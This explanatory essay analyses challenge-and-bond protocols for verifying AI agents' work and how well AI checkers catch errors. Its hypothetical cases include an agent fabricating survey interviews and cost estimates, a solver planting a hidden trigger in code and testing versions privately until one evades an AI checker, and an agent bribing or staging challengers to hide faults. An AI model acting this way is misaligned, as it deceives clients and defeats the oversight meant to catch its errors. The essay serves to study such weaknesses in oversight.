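An agent reports that it surveyed 400 drivers for a traffic forecast, but it made up 60 of the interviews. Challengers may suspect this from the pattern of the answers, but they can't prove it without the drivers' names. The agent may have a good reason to withhold the names, such as a promise of anonymity.

An auditor whom both sides trust could call 20 of the supposed drivers at random and would have about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one invented interview. The auditor can do this because they have access that ordinary challengers lack. Offering challengers a larger reward wouldn't give them that access or produce evidence that doesn't exist until year four.

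#### Faults concealed on purpose

A solver delivers a program for booking ferry tickets. It works normally unless someone types a particular string of 20 letters, which opens the customer database. There are about 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> possible 20-letter strings, so a tester trying a billion per second would need more than 600 billion years to try them all. A challenger could find the trigger by reading the code, but the solver knows this and will disguise it.

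The solver can also privately test its work on an AI checker before submitting it, as a false challenger can test arguments on an AI judge. If the checker catches 90 percent of deliberate faults and its misses are independent, a solver that tests 22 versions has a 90 percent chance of finding one that gets through. A detection rate measured on honest mistakes is therefore a poor guide to how many deliberate faults challengers will find. Marro and colleagues warn that their method could give false assurance if adversaries learn to construct errors that evade its checks.

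#### Collusion between solver and challenger

Suppose a resident discovers that the agent invented its cost estimates. If she challenges the plan successfully, the agent loses its $10,000 bond and she receives half. If the agent instead pays her $7,000 to keep quiet, she gets $2,000 more than she would from the challenge, and the agent loses $3,000 less. The town then accepts a plan that both of them know is faulty.

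This bargain is possible because the agent would lose more than the resident would receive. If she received the whole bond, the agent would have to offer her more than $10,000, which would make sense only if the agent also stood to lose its fee or future clients. Paying challengers only half the bond discourages agents from challenging themselves, but it also makes bribes affordable.

Bribery becomes harder when several people know about the error. If two residents have found it, either could still claim $5,000 alone, so the agent would have to pay each at least that much, and the bribes would total at least as much as the bond. Errors that only one person is likely to find are therefore the easiest to conceal through bribery. That person could take the money and have a friend file the challenge, but the agent can guard against this by promising to pay only after the challenge window closes.

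Colluders can also stage a challenge. A friend of the agent objects to a load rating without offering evidence and loses her $1,000 bond. If the rules award that bond to the agent, the agent can return it to her, so they lose only the judge's fee. The plan now has a record of surviving a challenge. If the rules forbid a second challenge to the same figure, the staged one also keeps anyone from challenging a real error in it. The town could avoid that by allowing another challenge whenever someone brings new evidence. Shi and Joo don't discuss collusion between solvers and challengers.

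#### Disagreements about values

The bridge plan closes a river crossing in July, when tourists fill the shops on the far side. Closing it in term time would spare the shopkeepers but give children a long detour to school. If everyone agrees on how many people each option would affect, and the brief doesn't rank the options, a shopkeeper who objects to the plan can't point to an error in it.

If she loses, or never files because she expects to lose, the town learns nothing about whether July was the better choice. No standard applies to that choice, so the plan isn't "correct" on this point. The town council could settle the question by a vote, which would at least make clear that someone chose whom to inconvenience. Marro and colleagues leave open whether their method applies to policy analysis, ethical reasoning or creative writing, where people often disagree in this way.

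### Will better AI make challenges sufficient?

Shi and Joo expect their protocol to become more effective as language models improve. They predict that the cost of a challenge will fall towards zero and the probability of detecting an error will approach one.

Cheaper checking would do a lot to ease the verifier's dilemma. In the inspection game, the share of bad plans equals the cost of an inspection divided by the bond. With a $10,000 bond, reducing the cost from $500 to $5 would lower that share from 5 percent to 0.05 percent.

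There is also evidence that checking is getting cheaper to run. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that smaller open models can approach frontier models' accuracy when given several specialized prompts, each covering a narrower part of the check.

A model can reduce only some of the costs. It could read the bridge plan for a few cents, but someone would still have to measure the steel, count the traffic and pay the judge.

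#### Solvers improve too

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models check one another's answers. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of the wrong answers from a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17 percent of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradict themselves, while strong ones tend to build a consistent argument on an early mistake. Part of the gap could be because the checker and the stronger solver are both Qwen models, but nearly all the checkers showed the same pattern.

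Suppose the weak solver is wrong 40 percent of the time, the strong one is wrong 10 percent of the time, and the checker accepts every correct answer. With the rejection rates above, the error rate among accepted answers falls from 40 to 17.6 percent for the weak solver, but only from 10 to 8.4 percent for the strong one. The client gets better work from the strong solver, but surviving the check is much weaker evidence that the strong solver's work is good.

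Using a stronger checker doesn't always solve this. Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy on hard mathematics problems levelled off at around 65 percent as checkers became more capable. The models are old by late-2026 standards, and current checkers would probably do better on the same problems. But solvers have also improved, and clients now give them harder work.

#### Longer work

Cheap AI labour also encourages clients to order more of it. If the cost of checking a page falls by 90 percent but reports become 20 times as long, checking a report costs twice as much as before.

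A longer report also has more places where challengers can miss an error. If they have an independent 90 percent chance of finding each error, they have an 81 percent chance of finding both errors in a 20-page report that contains two. They have only a 12 percent chance of finding every error in a 1,000-page report that contains 20, even though it has a fifth as many errors per page. If a long argument is obfuscated, even a very capable challenger may know that it is wrong but be unable to find the flaw.

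#### Models that make the same mistakes

If ten AI challengers each find 60 percent of faults independently, all ten miss a given fault about once in 10,000 cases. If instead a quarter of faults are invisible to all ten, and each challenger finds 80 percent of the rest, each still finds 60 percent overall, but together they miss at least 25 percent. If 20 percent of the work is faulty before the challenges, 5.9 percent of the work that survives all ten is faulty. Adding a hundred more such challengers would barely change this.

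*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected from random guesses. More accurate models made matching mistakes more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

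Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes and that AI judges were too generous to models that resembled them. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although on multiple-choice versions of the questions the smaller Qwen model was right 41 percent of the time and the Llama model 51 percent.

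Much newer models also tend to make errors on the same questions. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. They were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three together provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. Adding five weaker open models to a group of six frontier models raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8.

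The weaker models' mistakes were nearly unrelated to those of the frontier models. A platform might therefore benefit from including some weaker challengers, which could notice faults that all the strong ones miss. They would also raise more false alarms, so the judge would have more objections to reject.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* and found that checking works best when the solver and the checker come from different model families. Stronger models gained little from checking their own answers but were better at checking answers from other families. This supports Shi and Joo's expectation as long as model families remain different enough.

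How much two models' errors differ seems to depend on the task. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), Claude's and Gemini's errors had a correlation of only 0.12 across 62 tasks, while those of eight other models had an average correlation of 0.90. But in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the correlation between Claude's and Gemini's errors on forecasting questions was 0.74. A client therefore can't assume that two models that make different errors on one kind of work will do so on another.

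Shared errors do less harm to a challenge process than to a majority vote, because one challenger who sees the error can be enough. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the Colombian law questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5 percent, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, and a judge still has to work out which of the disagreeing models is right. The judge can check the notice period in the employment contract against the statute.
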